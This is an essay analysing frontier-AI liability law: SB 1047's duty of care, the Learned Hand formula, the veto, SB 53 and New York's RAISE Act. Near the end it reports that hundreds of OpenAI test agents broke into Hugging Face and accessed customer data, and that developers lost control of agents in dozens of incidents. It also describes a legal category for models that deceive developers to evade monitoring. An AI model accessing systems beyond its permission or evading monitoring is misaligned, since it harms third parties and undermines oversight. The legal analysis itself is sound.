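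This is a better reply to a16z than most supporters gave, because it challenges the assumption that developers are already careful. But Lessig did not show how common the failures were, and the new limits on fines had weakened the enforcement he was praising.

### Damages larger than the company

Tort law would have another problem even with clear rules and honest companies. A company may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, thought this was a serious danger with advanced AI, which could cause more harm than any company or insurer could pay for. He was writing about an earlier text of the bill, in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (May 2024).

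In a hypothetical example, a $20 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.5 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million. The precaution costs less than that, so a developer that omits it is negligent under the Learned Hand formula.

But if the developer is worth only $2 billion, it can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it at most 0.005 × $2 billion, or $10 million, in expected damages. A company that cares only about money won't spend $20 million to save $10 million, even if it is certain a court would find it negligent. At these odds, liability alone would persuade only a company worth more than $4 billion to take the precaution.

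Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train would be $10 million. If the state can collect the penalty only after harm occurs, it adds at most $50,000 (0.005 × $10 million) to the expected cost of omitting the precaution. It may add nothing, because the victims' claims would already have bankrupted the company. If the state can impose the penalty before harm occurs, it could add up to $10 million to the expected damages, bringing the cost of omission to $20 million, the same as the cost of the precaution.

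Even the July text's pre-harm penalties might therefore have been too small. If the state had only an even chance of discovering the omission, the penalty would add $5 million to the company's expected costs, and the company would still save money by skipping the precaution. For a repeat violation, with a maximum penalty of $30 million, the same odds would make the precaution the less expensive choice. Audits and whistleblowers would have made discovery more likely. An injunction doesn't depend on this calculation, because it orders the company to take the precaution.

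The largest developers were worth far more than $2 billion. OpenAI's investors valued it at $157 billion in October 2024, so a $10 billion judgment would not have exceeded its value. The problem was more serious for smaller companies that could barely afford to train a covered model, and for harms on the scale of a pandemic. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the problem is somewhat less severe under negligence, since a company that takes reasonable care can hope to avoid liability altogether.

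Weil wanted the bill to add strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their systems caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. He argued that this would push them to look for better precautions, while negligence law does little to encourage precautions that nobody has thought of yet. But the $2 billion company still could not pay the remaining $8 billion of the loss, so he also proposed compulsory insurance. If the company had to insure that $8 billion, omitting the precaution would raise its insurer's expected costs by $40 million, giving the insurer good reason to charge more or insist on the precaution.

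Legislators adopted neither proposal. The final bill did let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid paying. That would have helped victims when a corporate group had kept its money away from the company that trained the model, but not when the damages exceeded everything the group owned.

### Rinehart's objection to the formula

Rinehart argued that the Learned Hand formula leads to absurd results when the feared loss is very large. He quoted a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who reasoned that if AI could destroy everything of value, the loss is infinite and no precaution is too expensive. The commenter wrote that even if the loss is capped at $100 trillion, a 10 percent chance of doom would justify precautions costing up to $10 trillion.

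The second calculation holds only for a precaution that would eliminate the entire 10 percent risk, because P in the formula is the probability of the loss that a particular precaution would prevent. A test that reduced the chance of a $100 trillion loss by one in a million would justify spending $100 million, a large but finite sum for one test. The formula does fail for an infinite loss, but courts would be dealing with smaller disasters, since, as the commenter conceded, nobody would be left to sue after a true doomsday.

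Uncertainty about P is a more serious difficulty. If a precaution reduces the chance of a $100 trillion loss by one in 100 million, the formula justifies spending $1 million on it. If the reduction is one in 10,000, the figure is $10 billion. Nobody in 2024 could have told a court with any confidence which estimate was closer. SB 1047 made other developers' protocols relevant, which courts could assess more easily, but that comparison wouldn't help much if the whole industry was careless.

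Rinehart blamed the absurdity on attempts to "mandate these ideas into law". But developers already owed a duty of reasonable care, and courts could already use the formula to judge whether they had met it. If the formula can't handle catastrophic risks, that is a problem for existing tort law too, and a reason to doubt that existing law is enough. SB 1047 would have changed when courts faced the problem. In a negligence suit, a court knows what went wrong and how much damage it did, but a judge considering an injunction before any harm would have had only forecasts. Much the same difficulty led Anthropic to prefer deterrence.

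## The veto and what followed, September 2024 to December 2026

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he gave different reasons from a16z's. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's selection of models by computing power and cost, because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, or more so. He warned that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

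The complaint about settings makes more sense for hiring software or medical tools than for critical harms. Someone who wants help with a pathogen chooses where to use the model, and an ordinary chatbot may be enough. The complaint about size is more serious, but it implies that the bill covered too little. If existing law already dealt with these harms, it would hardly matter that SB 1047 left out small models.

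Newsom agreed with Wiener that precautions were needed. He wrote that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that safety protocols "must be adopted", and he disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve". He came closest to the redundancy objection when he mentioned other work in progress: federal guidance on national security risks, state studies of threats to infrastructure, and more than a dozen AI bills he had signed over the previous month. But he offered these as examples of policy based on evidence, not as reasons to do nothing more, and none of them required developers to guard against critical harms.

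### Casado's appeal to history

In December 2024 Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, described holding developers liable as a break with 30 to 40 years of policy. He was mostly right about how American law has treated software companies. Their contracts disclaim responsibility for many losses, the economic loss rule blocks many other claims, and since 1996 a federal statute has protected websites from most liability for what their users post. But California's general duty of care dates from 1872 and has no exception for software.

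Casado's statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law was enough. If holding developers responsible for misuse would have broken with the past, then existing law wasn't already doing it, and SB 1047 would have changed something. The two positions are compatible only if punishing attackers is sufficient by itself, which a16z assumed but did not state in its August letter. Decades of software with little developer liability are some evidence for that premise, since the industry grew quickly and nobody used ordinary software such as spreadsheets to kill thousands of people, but they are weak evidence about a product that might help someone build a weapon.

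### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Although he had objected to SB 1047's size-based threshold, the new law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves most of its duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

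New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care against critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
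| Write, follow and publish a safety policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess catastrophic risk before release | Yes | As the developer's own policy provides | As the developer's own policy provides |
| Protect the model against theft | Yes | Describe the protections in the policy | Describe the protections in the policy |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
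| Hire an outside auditor | Every year | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees responsible for the gravest risks | No new protection |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California and New York laws dropped the general duty of care, which overlapped with negligence law. They kept requirements to publish policies and report incidents, which negligence law doesn't impose, and California also kept some protection for whistleblowers. The change is clearest in New York, where the version the legislature passed in June 2025 still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

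Cost and political opposition explain better than redundancy why SB 53 left out SB 1047's duty of care. Legislators also dropped audits and the shutdown requirement, which tort law doesn't supply. A large lab that already publishes a safety policy can comply with SB 53 without changing much, and Anthropic supported the bill.

Even the duties that survived were weakened during the bargaining. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added an exception for misleading statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that the final wording also left out thousands of low- and mid-level staff. San Francisco Public Press'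 *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that New York's legislators had largely preserved stiff fines. Later amendments cut those fines too.

In one respect, SB 53 is stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed. The Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own published policy, even if nobody has been hurt and no danger is imminent. The fine is small, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company in that group, but the rule has already given outsiders something to check. In September 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A missing assessment alone could not support a negligence claim.

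Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Published policies in court

SB 53 doesn't require developers to take reasonable care, but it may affect how courts judge whether they did. Suppose a developer's policy promises that outside experts will test every new model for help with pathogens, but the company skips the test and an attacker uses the model to hurt people. The victims can show the jury the policy. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court treated an employer's safety rules as evidence of due care, though not conclusive proof, because they indicate what precautions the employer thought necessary.

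The victims can also show what rival developers promised. If most rivals ran the test, skipping it looks careless. The developer could be found negligent even if no rival ran it, because Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

The developer would also have violated SB 53 by breaking its own policy. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence when someone violates a statute and the violation causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. This presumption could spare victims much of the work of proving carelessness, as van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out about safety statutes generally. The developer could reply that legislators meant SB 53 to inform the public, not to set a standard of care, and a court might well agree.

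A developer can use the same evidence in its defence if it followed a policy at least as strict as its rivals'. But companies may respond by promising little, since a vague policy is hard to break. SB 1047 would have discouraged this by making the quality of the protocol count. Negligence law also discourages it, but only through the threat of later lawsuits.

Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, thought lawsuits were a poor basis for governing frontier AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that the government authorise and oversee private bodies to certify developers that opted in. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. There is a good case for replacing lawsuits with something more predictable. Courts make rules one dispute at a time, often years after the event, and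 a jury deciding how careful a developer should have been can't consider all the ways people could misuse a general-purpose model.

Ball's proposal would leave developers with less liability than they have now, so he was hardly on Wiener's side. But he wasn't making the redundancy objection either, since he wanted to replace part of existing law with a new certification system.

To make liability work better, Aidan Kierans and colleagues proposed detailed safety documentation for frontier developers in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), drawing on nuclear power, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. They argued that secrecy about testing and safeguards makes it hard to verify a company's claims or establish who should be liable after harm. If developers already owe the public reasonable care, a court needs such records to tell whether they took it. A disclosure law could therefore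 add a great deal even if the duty already exists.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. During the test, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. The damage was far below SB 1047's threshold for critical harm, but the break-in is the closest real test so far of how existing law treats an attack that no human intended.

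A human hacker who did this deliberately would plainly have committed a crime. But OpenAI meant to run a test, and nothing suggests that it wanted its agents to attack another company. As with the bill's third category of critical harm, it is possible that no one committed a crime.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is trying to show that OpenAI did break California's computer crime law. It sued on 29 September under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs base a civil claim on a violation of another statute. The computer crime law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness"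 (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST wants an injunction, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The law removes one defense but doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents would do, and OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability. LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to the incident, which may be enough, since the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

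### California's suit

The state has an easier route. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the state also says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

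Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Misleading statements could cost far more, because courts can count each statement as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a related one for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh.

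OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about other labs may be fair criticism of Bonta's choice of target, but it would not excuse carelessness under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*.

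Neither Xinhua nor Boone lists SB 53 among the laws Bonta invoked. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state had already decided the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for incident reports. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

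SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. A developer would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request, or a failure of important controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. The Attorney General might have heard about some of the 80 incidents as they happened, instead of after opening an investigation. But SB 1047 also had a gap, because its duty to assess a model before use didn't apply to models that a developer was only training or evaluating. OpenAI would still have needed a protocol and the ability to shut the model down.

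Wiener now thinks the narrower law, SB 53, was a mistake. Newsom's office told Mission Local that it "was designed to be updated" as threats changed. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Bonta's suit is better evidence for the redundancy objection than anything in a16z's letter. He is using laws much older than SB 1047 against a developer, without waiting for mass casualties. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him comparing AI to cars and toys and saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". Neither of his legal claims requires an injured victim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court used public nuisance law to make former lead paint manufacturers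 pay to remove hazards from homes before more children were poisoned.

In principle, the state could have used these laws against the careless company in the power-grid example before the attack. But it would have had to persuade a judge that releasing an untested model was an unfair business practice or a public nuisance, and no California court had settled that question for AI. Under SB 1047, it would only have had to show that the company hadn't run the tests. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what OpenAI chose to say about its safety practices, so a similar claim would be harder to bring against a developer that had promised nothing.
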